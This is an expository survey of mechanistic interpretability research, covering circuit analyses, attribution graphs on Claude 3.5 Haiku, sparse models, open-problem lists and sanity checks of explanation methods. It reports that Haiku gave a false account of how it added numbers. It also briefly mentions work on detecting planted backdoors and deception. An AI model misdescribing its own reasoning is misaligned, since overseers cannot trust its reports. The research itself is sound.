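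Other tests went less well. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the preference fell by only 5 per cent, because eight backup heads took over. A complete circuit should also behave like the full model when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed this test when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time, but when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 87 per cent of the original preference. A cruder circuit did about as badly in that search. They also didn't explain the role of the model's MLP layers, which are the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. The model can't do the task at all when every MLP layer after the first is removed.

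Through a large, careful effort, Wang and colleagues produced a good account of the main way a small model does one simple task. They acknowledged the gaps in this account and named larger models as the next challenge.

### The first test on a large model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues took up that challenge in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), using Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the text of the right answer to the letter A, B, C or D. A version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 26 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve, while the large version did so 68 per cent of the time.

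The existing methods worked at this size. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each attention head and MLP layer directly raised the score of the correct letter. Of more than 5,000 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. When they copied the activations of these 45 from one question to another, the model's answers almost exactly matched those expected from the copied activations.

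Lieberum and colleagues had less success in explaining what the components compute. Some heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. They compressed the signals that guide these heads into three dimensions without losing performance, and the signals seemed to represent something like "the nth item in a list". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this interpretation explained only part of the heads' behaviour. They also deliberately left out how the model knows the answer, which is most of what one would want to understand. The study showed that researchers can locate the important parts of a large model without fully understanding what those parts compute.

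### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that builds circuits from features instead of whole attention heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models.

The researchers begin by building a replacement model. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate the MLP layers. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If a(k) is the list of feature strengths at layer k, and D(k→m) holds the contributions of those features to layer m, the imitation of layer m's output is:

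ŷ(m) = D(1→m) a(1) + D(2→m) a(2) + … + D(m→m) a(m)

Training reduces the difference between ŷ(m) and the real output at every layer, while a penalty keeps most features at zero. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on 50 per cent of prompts, after the researchers excluded the easiest ones.

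That is too low for the replacement to stand in for the original, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They add the missing part of each MLP output as an "error node", which has no interpretation, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The two models then give identical outputs on that prompt. With the attention patterns and a few scaling factors fixed, the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

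A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the strength of the source feature, and w(s→t) is the sum over all direct routes from the source to the target. The effects on a feature sum to its total input, so the researchers can trace an output token back through the features that produced it. The full graph can have millions of connections. An algorithm removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The researchers then group similar features by hand, and suppress or swap features in the original model to test the graph's predictions.

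When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path approximates the size of the sum and another computes the last digit. However, when asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

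Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes represents a rhyming word before it starts the line that ends with it. They had expected the model to select the word only when it reached the end of the line. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In 25 other poems, they injected features for a word of their choice, and the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

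"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimated that its method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples came from that quarter. Even in those cases, the researchers thought they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their most consistent finding was that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully.

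Attention is a large part of the problem. The method copies attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain why information moves from one word to another. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed little more than the letter B being copied from the correct option. It didn't show how the model had picked that option, which is part of what Lieberum and colleagues had tried to explain in Chinchilla two years earlier. Ameisen and colleagues gave an even simpler example, in which a model repeats the name "Sally" after "Aunt", and acknowledged that older methods explain it better.

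An attribution graph also covers only one prompt, whereas a program has to cover every input. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read general rules from the replacement model's weights. They succeeded for the addition of small numbers, but elsewhere interference between features often hid the useful connections. Mainly for this reason, attribution graphs don't amount to the reverse compilation Olah had hoped for. A replacement model with 30 million features doesn't exceed the length he had expected of the code, but it isn't faithful enough to the original model.

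Researchers have since extended attribution graphs to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that accepts images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) to models that generate images. In the most informative follow-up on planning, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen studied openly available Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They objected that many earlier reports of planning showed only that one could predict a later word from a model's activations. They counted a model as planning only if a representation of a future word both caused that word and shaped the words before it.

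One simple test used the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, and it did worse when the researchers switched off its features for the planned word. In rhyming couplets, however, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead. They often identified a rhyme early, but it did not shape the rest of the line as "rabbit" had in Haiku. This suggests that planning whole lines of verse isn't a general property of language models, though it doesn't refute the result on Haiku, which is a different model.

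The method also takes a lot of labour. In the work on vision-language models, human experts still had to derive the final circuit from the graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way for language models to label and group the features, though with only one model and a limited set of tasks. Testing such tools on circuits that people have already worked out is unreliable, because language models have been trained on text about those circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's description of the circuit from Wang and colleagues. The description gets the main classes of heads right but wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery, which looks much more like recall than analysis.

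### Training networks to be legible

Another approach is to train networks whose circuits are simple from the start. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

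The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for a circuit, meaning the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when every other part was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the parts in the circuit badly damaged performance, so the model relied on them.

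One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough for a person to check every one.

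The circuit for closing nested lists provides the best evidence of real understanding. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure, including in other networks, is stronger evidence for an explanation than a high score for reproducing known behaviour.

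Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. On more complex tasks, some neurons still had several meanings.

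Later work supports the basic finding. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of active neurons rather than the number of non-zero weights. In an automated test of whether an explanation of a neuron predicts when it activates, its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for those of an ordinary model with the same prediction error and 0.5 for chance. Widening the ordinary model to match the sparse one raised its score only to 0.667, so most of the gain came from sparsity.

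The company Guide Labs has applied a less computationally demanding version of the idea to a much larger model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with an extra module just before its output layer. The module divides each prediction into contributions from named concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000, and a remainder. The module accounts for 4 per cent of the parameters, and the loss in performance it caused did not grow with scale. The model came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark scores of similar models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

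That is a much smaller sacrifice than Gao and colleagues made, but it makes less of the model interpretable. The module shows which concepts contribute to a word, while the layers below it, which compute those concepts, remain an ordinary network. The result is closer to what Rudin wanted, a model with its explanation built in, than to reverse compilation.

The claim that people can rigorously study and understand circuits has proved partly true. Researchers have understood some circuits well enough to predict new failures. But the clearest explanations come from simple tasks or from networks trained to be easy to explain. Explanations of ordinary language models leave out a great deal.

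### Do stronger models become easier to interpret?

In 2019 Olah liked to illustrate his forecast about stronger models with a graph of interpretability against model strength. The line starts high because the coefficients of a simple statistical model are easy to read. It then falls because somewhat larger networks lack the capacity to express the right concepts and use confused ones instead. It rises again as stronger models form crisper concepts. Beyond human level, Olah expected it to fall once more, because the concepts would still be crisp but alien to people. His main evidence for the rise was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier.

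Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this part of the graph directly in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine image classifiers that differed in size, design and training data. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a particular unit, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. People who understand what a unit detects should choose correctly. The study collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units from over 1,900 people.

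When shown photographs as examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine models, and neither larger models nor more training data helped. The newest designs did slightly worse than the oldest model in the study, GoogLeNet, which is also called InceptionV1. The trend that Olah had seen between AlexNet and InceptionV1 therefore seems to have stopped at the network he was studying. When people saw artificial images instead of photographs, more accurate models were, if anything, harder to interpret.

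The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) searched language models of up to 30 billion parameters for neurons with close counterparts in separately trained models. These shared neurons became more selective as models grew, as Olah's graph would suggest, but their number grew only as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. The total grew about 50-fold between the smallest and largest language models, from 40,000 to 2 million. At those rates, the number of shared neurons would grow only 7- to 15-fold, and their share of the total would fall to between a seventh and a third of what it was. The remaining neurons, which stayed less selective, therefore make up a growing majority in larger models.

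A defender of the graph could reply that Olah was talking about concepts, and that superposition can hide a crisp concept from anyone who looks at single neurons. Lindsey and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They found that the features that activate on the same paragraph in English, French and Chinese overlap more in Haiku than in a smaller model. This suggests that Haiku's features are more general, as one would expect if concepts become clearer with scale. However, they compared only two models, and a feature shared between languages isn't necessarily easy for a person to understand. Madsen and colleagues also found that their measures of interpretability improved with scale, but they had trained their models for interpretability.

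The evidence does not support the predicted rise in interpretability for units in image classifiers, and only partly supports it for language models. None of these studies tested whether interpretability then falls as models adopt alien concepts, so that prediction is still open. Hubinger doubted that the fall would happen if AI systems helped people interpret the models, so a test would have to specify whether people had that help.

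### The obstacles, and the case for carrying on

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had turned to more limited goals and listed the main obstacles to full reverse-engineering. One is self-repair, in which other components take over when one is removed, as Wang and colleagues had found with the backup heads. Researchers usually measure a component's importance by removing it, so self-repair can make the component that normally contributes most to the result look almost irrelevant. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that something similar had distorted their results on Chinchilla.

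Superposition across layers is harder to get around. A cross-layer transcoder deals with it by merging steps that several layers repeat, but this can change the resulting account of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues compared one with transcoders trained separately for each layer, using a prompt about Copenhagen. The per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but in the longer one, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also strengthened each other from layer to layer. If the original model does the same, the shorter graph omits it.

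People also use models differently than they did in 2020. InceptionV1 took one image and gave one answer, whereas current models write long chains of thought, call outside tools and respond to the results. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next, and models usually pick tokens partly at random. An attribution graph explains one token, so explaining an answer that took a thousand tokens of reasoning would require a thousand graphs and an account of how they fit together. The DeepMind team added that it saw no sign of dictionary methods' large errors going away, or of inherently interpretable models becoming efficient enough for frontier use.

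Those who still pursue full reverse-engineering accept most of this. Gao and colleagues agree that their method will never fully explain a frontier model, but they think it can help indirectly. They would like to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3. If ordinary models use the same kinds of circuit, researchers would then know what to look for in them. The bracket-counting failure appeared in both sparse and ordinary models, which is modest evidence that the two use the same kinds of circuit.

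Gao and colleagues also trained "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, which made it much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They suggest using this method on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception, which would take far less work than explaining a whole model. They hope to use AI systems to analyse circuits too large for people to read, and simpler parts would make that easier.

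Lindsey and colleagues argue from the history of science for continuing the ambitious work. Biologists spent a long time describing what they saw through microscopes before they had good theories, and the failures of a new instrument show what to improve next. But this argument would justify continuing after almost any result. The DeepMind team doesn't rule out that the ambitious work will succeed, but wants to judge it, like any other method, by how much it helps with practical tasks.

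Olah's hope of turning a whole network into faithful, readable code is still open, because it had no deadline and nobody has shown that it's impossible. Gao and colleagues, who have come closest on a small scale, raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. That would rule out what Olah hoped for.

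## Open-problem lists compared with later work

The hope of turning a whole network into readable code is too broad to test directly, but researchers have also published lists of smaller problems that are easier to check. Listing a problem is a modest prediction that somebody can make progress on it and that the answer will be worth having. Later researchers may have solved it, reached the same goal another way, or ignored it.

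### Nanda's 200 problems

The longest list is Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, from December 2022. A numbered copy on the website Coda has 339 entries rather than 200, though some are only hints or follow-ups to the previous entry. The entries are sorted into nine categories and graded from A (easiest) to D.

| Category | Entries | Example | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
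| Toy language models | 23 | Reverse-engineer a neuron in a one-layer model | Bypassed |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | Does dropout explain backup heads? | Answered: not by itself |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | How does a small model sort a list? | Answered |
| Polysemanticity and superposition | 45 | Detect base64 in a one-layer model with a linear probe | Bypassed |
| Training dynamics | 38 | What does fine-tuning change inside a model? | Partly answered |
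| Techniques, tooling and automation | 59 | Automate the search for circuits | Partly answered |
| Image models | 18 | Do curve detectors form suddenly during training? | Apparently ignored |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | Do some agents learn to plan without a planning algorithm? | Answered: yes |
| Learned features | 63 | Find neurons for Python code or proper nouns | Bypassed |

The question about backup heads has the clearest answer. Nanda wondered whether the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so might cause it to develop backups. In 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar compensation in a language model trained without dropout. Nanda had also asked whether there was a general pattern behind the backups. The effect turned out to be common, and his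 team at DeepMind later listed it, under the name self-repair, among its obstacles.

The reinforcement-learning problem also has a good answer. Earlier research had suggested that some game-playing agents learn to plan without being given a planning algorithm, and Nanda proposed looking inside one. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues did so with an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Using linear probes, they found the agent's plans in its activations, and editing those plans changed what it did.

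Other answers cover only part of what Nanda asked. Wang and colleagues had traced their circuit by hand, and in 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated much of that search with an algorithm that tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those that matter. People still had to work out what the remaining parts did. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues reported in 2024 that a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama tracked which object was in which box using much the same circuit as the original, only more effectively. Their study covered one task, while Nanda had asked about fine-tuning in general.

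Many of the bypassed problems treated neurons as the unit to explain. Nanda suggested training a linear probe for a simple property, such as whether text is in base64, on the neurons of a one-layer model. Ten months later, Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find base64 features in a one-layer model. Sparse autoencoders also replaced most of the searches for individual neurons that make up the category on learned features. Nobody seems to have checked whether curve detectors in image models form suddenly, but in 2024 Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors that examining individual neurons had missed.

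One entry in Nanda's list came close to sparse autoencoders, which the list did not include. Nanda proposed applying dimensionality reduction to neuron activations over a large amount of text to see whether the resulting directions were interpretable. But dimensionality reduction produces fewer directions than there are neurons, whereas a sparse autoencoder can produce many more.

Several entries became dated because they depended on particular tools or models. One relied on a chatbot that the research group CarperAI had not yet released, and another was a plan to use GPT-3 as a research assistant. OpenAI tried something similar to that plan in 2023, using GPT-4 to write explanations for every neuron in a version of GPT-2, but most of the explanations scored poorly. By the middle of 2024, the safety organisation Apollo Research thought that Nanda's list had been very useful to newcomers but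 that many of its ideas no longer reflected the research frontier.

### What the tracker counted

Jay Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* also publicly tracked progress, with one column for existing work and another for people working on a problem or wanting to. A play-money prediction market on it, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), opened in July 2023, when 12 of the 339 entries, or about 3.5 per cent, had existing work. In September 2024, after trades by only eight people, the market's estimate for the end of that year was 23 per cent, or about 78 entries.

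It is unclear how the market resolved, and its rules allowed very different answers. The creator planned to use the Coda copy, or the spreadsheet if Coda became obviously untrustworthy. On Coda, only 12 entries have written notes, most of which just name someone who intended to work on the problem, and the latest date is April 2024. The spreadsheet has notes from 2025.

About 19 of the spreadsheet's first 98 problems have existing work, which isn't far from the market's estimate. These 98 make up the first three categories and the start of the fourth. Work exists for 11 of the 33 algorithmic problems, 6 of the 38 on circuits and none of the 23 on toy language models. The share for the whole list would be below 6 per cent if none of the other 241 problems had existing work, and about 19 per cent if they had it at the same rate as the first 98.

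Under the market's rules, any completed post, paper or other document counted, so neither figure would be the share of problems solved, despite the market's title. One contributor linked a student's final project and described it as a partial solution. Another wrote that a paper "may tackle the problem". The work listed beside a question about how models continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" includes two serious pieces, but also a preliminary result from a hackathon.

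The entry on addition shows the difference best. Nanda listed the problem under larger models, but the work linked to it explains small transformers trained only to do arithmetic. One of the links also appears beside a separate problem about five-digit sums, so one explanation counts toward two problems. No one traced addition in a general language model until 2025, when Lindsey and colleagues did so in Claude 3.5 Haiku, more than a year after the problem counted as finished under the market's rule.

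The tracker also misses some answers to the problems it lists. The entry on dropout and backup heads is blank, although McGrath and colleagues had answered it in 2023. The entry on Othello-GPT, the network trained on Othello games, is also blank, although researchers had worked out by then how it represents the stones. Volunteers kept the record, and people have little reason to update a spreadsheet after they publish a paper.

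In September 2024, the six traders in a companion market, *In 2025, category distribution for solved problems*, expected 27 per cent of the solved problems to come from circuits, but only 6 per cent from polysemanticity and superposition and 5 per cent from learned features. Those last two categories contain almost a third of the entries and cover the subjects that sparse autoencoders changed most. The traders may have been right about the entries, but their forecast would have been little help in predicting the field's direction, because most of the progress on those subjects came from a method that wasn't on the list.

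### DARPA and the users

The academic lists are harder to check item by item, because they describe whole programmes of work. DARPA's XAI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. According to Gunning and Aha, its teams followed three strategies: training deep networks to learn features that people could understand, using models with a more readable structure, and fitting a simple model to the behaviour of a black box. The teams then had to test their explanations on users, which few researchers had done carefully before.

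Gunning and three colleagues reported in a 2021 retrospective that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. However, explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and could worsen it when they took too much effort to follow. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. The programme did not find a method that suited every user and every task.

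In 2022, Hendrycks and a co-author published a list of open problems that included the criticism that DARPA had put "several tens of millions of dollars" into transparency research and that nothing solid had come of it. They did not necessarily endorse every criticism they listed. This one seems unfair to the user studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked in 2017 for tests with real people, and DARPA's teams ran them and learned when explanations help. It is a fairer criticism of the explanation methods, few of which are now central to work on large language models.

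DARPA's expectation that better explanations would help users has been partly borne out for the sort of system DARPA had in mind, in which the intended user, an analyst, receives one recommendation at a time. An explanation can then point to the part of an image or the item of evidence that mattered most. A current language model may write thousands of words and use several tools before it finishes a task, so there is no single recommendation to explain.

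### Rudin's ten challenges

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues favoured models that are interpretable by design and listed ten challenges. Three concerned models small enough to read outright: decision trees and other logical rules, scoring systems, and additive models, which add up a separate effect for each variable. Two concerned disentangling the concepts inside neural networks, one with labelled examples and one without. The other five were to build models that reason from past cases, visualize complicated data faithfully, build physical or causal knowledge into models, describe the "Rashomon set" of models that predict about equally well, and make reinforcement learning interpretable.

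The Rashomon set contains all the models that predict about equally well on the same data. It matters to Rudin's argument that people usually don't have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. If thousands of different models do equally well, at least one is probably simple. In 2022 Rudin and several colleagues published a method that lists the entire set for small decision trees, so a hospital or a court could choose among equally accurate trees for other reasons, such as fairness.

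Rudin's best evidence comes from tabular data, where each case is a row of meaningful numbers. Her claim holds for decisions such as those based on the risk of rearrest or seizures. Her 2018 paper gives a rule that predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from Florida, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used and whose formula is secret. Rudin also helped develop a score for seizure risk in intensive care, which doctors can add up by hand from a few features of a brain recording.

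Rudin's programme has not carried over to the largest models. Text has no columns, as a table does, whose effects can be added up, and nobody has written a short set of rules that can hold a conversation. The nearest attempts are OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which need far more computing power than ordinary models, and Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter model, which is interpretable only near its output. This doesn't refute Rudin's argument, which was about high-stakes decisions rather than chatbots. But her programme offers little to a hospital that wants to use a general language model for a job no simple model can do.

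Rudin and colleagues chose an important problem when they listed disentangling a network without labels as a challenge. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders are attempting something very similar, and it became the most popular problem in mechanistic interpretability. But most of them rejected Rudin and colleagues' approach and try to explain networks that have already been trained, a practice Rudin distrusts.

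### The list that left interpretability out

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues listed four problems for safety research: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers matters such as cybersecurity. The list left out interpretability, and an omission can also be a prediction. Hendrycks has since said that he excluded it because he was sceptical of the mechanistic approach.

The paper doesn't establish whether that was the reason, because it has no section on interpretability and doesn't explain the absence. Hendrycks and his three co-authors expressed strong support for related research on policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, but did not mention interpretability there either. They also described their list as non-exhaustive.

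The omission is smaller than it looks, given what they did include. They proposed planting flaws, predicting capabilities from weights, and holding a contest between attackers and auditors to test methods for detecting backdoors, which are hidden flaws that a secret trigger sets off. They also warned that language models give fluent explanations of themselves that are "entirely fabricated". Haiku's false account of how it adds is a later example.

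The 2022 list is better evidence of what Hendrycks thought. This time "transparency" was one of 12 areas. It had the top rating for importance, but it was the only area with the lowest rating for both neglectedness and tractability. He and his co-author wrote that the field had struggled throughout its existence to find "a solid line of attack", lacked metrics, and had failed at goals it set itself, such as finding a function that another person had hidden in a model. They argued that even labeling every neuron would not necessarily make a model understandable. One criticism was that researchers who care about deception or hidden backdoors should try to detect those directly.

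By 2022 he was sceptical, mostly about explaining a model part by part, but he was still open to looking inside models. A separate area in the same list, "honest AI", included working out what a model holds to be true, perhaps from its internal representations, and he rated it more neglected and more tractable. Under the broadest definition of mechanistic interpretability, some of the work he favoured would count as part of the field he doubted.

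In the 2021 paper's version of the scale, the lowest tractability rating meant that even a large research effort probably wouldn't be very fruitful yet. As a scientific forecast this was too pessimistic, since within two years of the second list Templeton and colleagues had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. His complaint about labels has held up better, because having millions of labelled features has not made the model understandable as a whole. The 2022 assessment was partly correct, while the 2021 omission is too ambiguous to score.

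### The list of 2025

In January 2025, about 30 researchers from 18 organisations (Sharkey et al.) published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review for the funder Schmidt Sciences. It divides the problems into three groups: improving the methods, applying them to particular goals, and dealing with their social and political consequences.

Superposition remains an open problem, but the questions about it have changed. In 2022 Nanda asked whether toy models of superposition resembled real networks and how to find overlapping features. By 2025 researchers had a standard tool for finding them, dictionary learning, and many of the open problems were about its faults: it left large reconstruction errors, it assumed that features are directions, and a dictionary of activations didn't explain the computation that produced them. This is probably the best sign of progress in the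 comparison, because nobody could have listed those faults before people had used the tool.

Nanda's problems about checking the methods also remained open. He had asked readers to find cases where the standard techniques break, and a quantitative way to show that a proposed circuit is the true one. Sharkey and colleagues still wanted better ways to validate explanations. Nanda, a leading enthusiast, and Hendrycks, a leading sceptic, had both identified this weakness, Hendrycks in his 2022 list of objections. Problems about automation and other kinds of network persisted too.

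The 2025 review has no equivalent for most of Nanda's small puzzles, including how a model turns names into email addresses or closes HTML tags. Instead, it lists practical aims that he had hardly listed as problems, such as monitoring models, controlling them, and predicting what they will do in new situations. It also adds a section on policy.

Some of these changes reflect differences between the lists rather than changes in the field. Nanda was writing for beginners, who need a project they can finish, while a funder needs to know where a large amount of money might help. A funder's review in 2022 would probably have left out HTML tags too. A problem can disappear because somebody solved it, because people lost interest, or because it was too small to mention, and one that persists may be important or just very difficult. The agreement between the lists is also weaker evidence than it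 seems, because Nanda co-wrote the 2025 review, which presents a synthesis that its individual authors do not necessarily share.

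## Head-to-head tests of interpretability methods against simpler ones

In 2022, Nanda and Hendrycks both worried that the field had no good way to check its explanations. Other critics proposed a practical test of whether interpretability tools help people do a job better than simpler methods would. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks and called the state of the research "largely unproductive". They complained that researchers often presented a few successful cases, many in toy models, and treated plausible explanations as established ones. They wanted researchers to test their methods on randomly chosen tasks and to compare tools by how well they help people find flaws planted in a model.

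Stephen Casper, a co-author, developed the argument in the 12 posts of *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023). If interpretability is supposed to help with advanced AI, he asked, "shouldn't we be seeing tools that are more helpful on real world problems?" He also worked on a benchmark for finding trojans hidden in networks, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). In August 2023, Segerie reviewed the proposed uses of interpretability and doubted nearly all of them, arguing that other approaches existed even for deception.

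These criticisms of existing work included no dates or probabilities, although Casper later put numbers on ten predictions. But they imply that interpretability would keep producing striking examples while its tools failed to compete with simple methods on practical tasks, and experiments can test that forecast.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Computer vision researchers already had a warning from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A basic saliency map shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for a class, such as "bird". Other methods modify this calculation to produce cleaner pictures. To test whether the pictures depend on what the network has learned, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and redrew the maps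 at each stage.

The basic map and the maps from GradCAM, another popular method, changed as they should when the researchers destroyed parts of the network. But Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. Such maps can't help anyone find a fault in a model, because they would look almost the same if the model had learned nothing.

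Some methods multiply each pixel's value by its effect on the score. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values had broken down. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero, so the product there is zero whatever the network's weights. The digit therefore stands out on the map even if the network can't recognise digits.

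In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The Guided Backprop maps still highlighted most of the digit. Some of the failing methods produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses neither a model nor training data. The researchers concluded that looking at the pictures is a poor way to judge an explanation.

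In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of test to sparse autoencoders, which had by then been popular for over a year. They trained the autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature. A high score means the description fits the feature.

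The random models often scored close to the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a similar control on a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues also found one in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. A likely reason for the close scores is that language is full of rare, distinct words, and a random network can pass that structure on. A feature that activates on only one word is easy to describe, so it scores well even though training has contributed nothing to it.

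In the later layers, however, the trained models' features activated on a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, while the random models' features mostly still activated on only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore concluded that a good average score is weak evidence that autoencoders find something real in trained models, not that they find nothing real.

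Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They tried fixing its feature directions at random values, fixing the weights that determine when each feature activates, and letting the directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, the constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge.

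One of these handicaps is milder than it sounds. The directions that could move had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A direction at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with something the autoencoder has learned, which is a strong resemblance in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. Good results from this version therefore don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

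The second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time and some far more common than others. Four standard kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the best recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without recovering most of the underlying features.

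### The rival bet of 2023

In October 2023, the same month as *Towards Monosemanticity*, another group proposed a much simpler way of working with activations. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) described a "top-down" approach, in which a researcher starts with a concept such as honesty and looks for the activity that goes with it across a whole layer, rather than dividing the network into features and then looking for a useful one. The paper reported progress on safety problems including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The approach fits the 2022 advice of Hendrycks, a co-author, to look for deception directly. He has continued to criticize mechanistic interpretability, for example in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by AI Frontiers.

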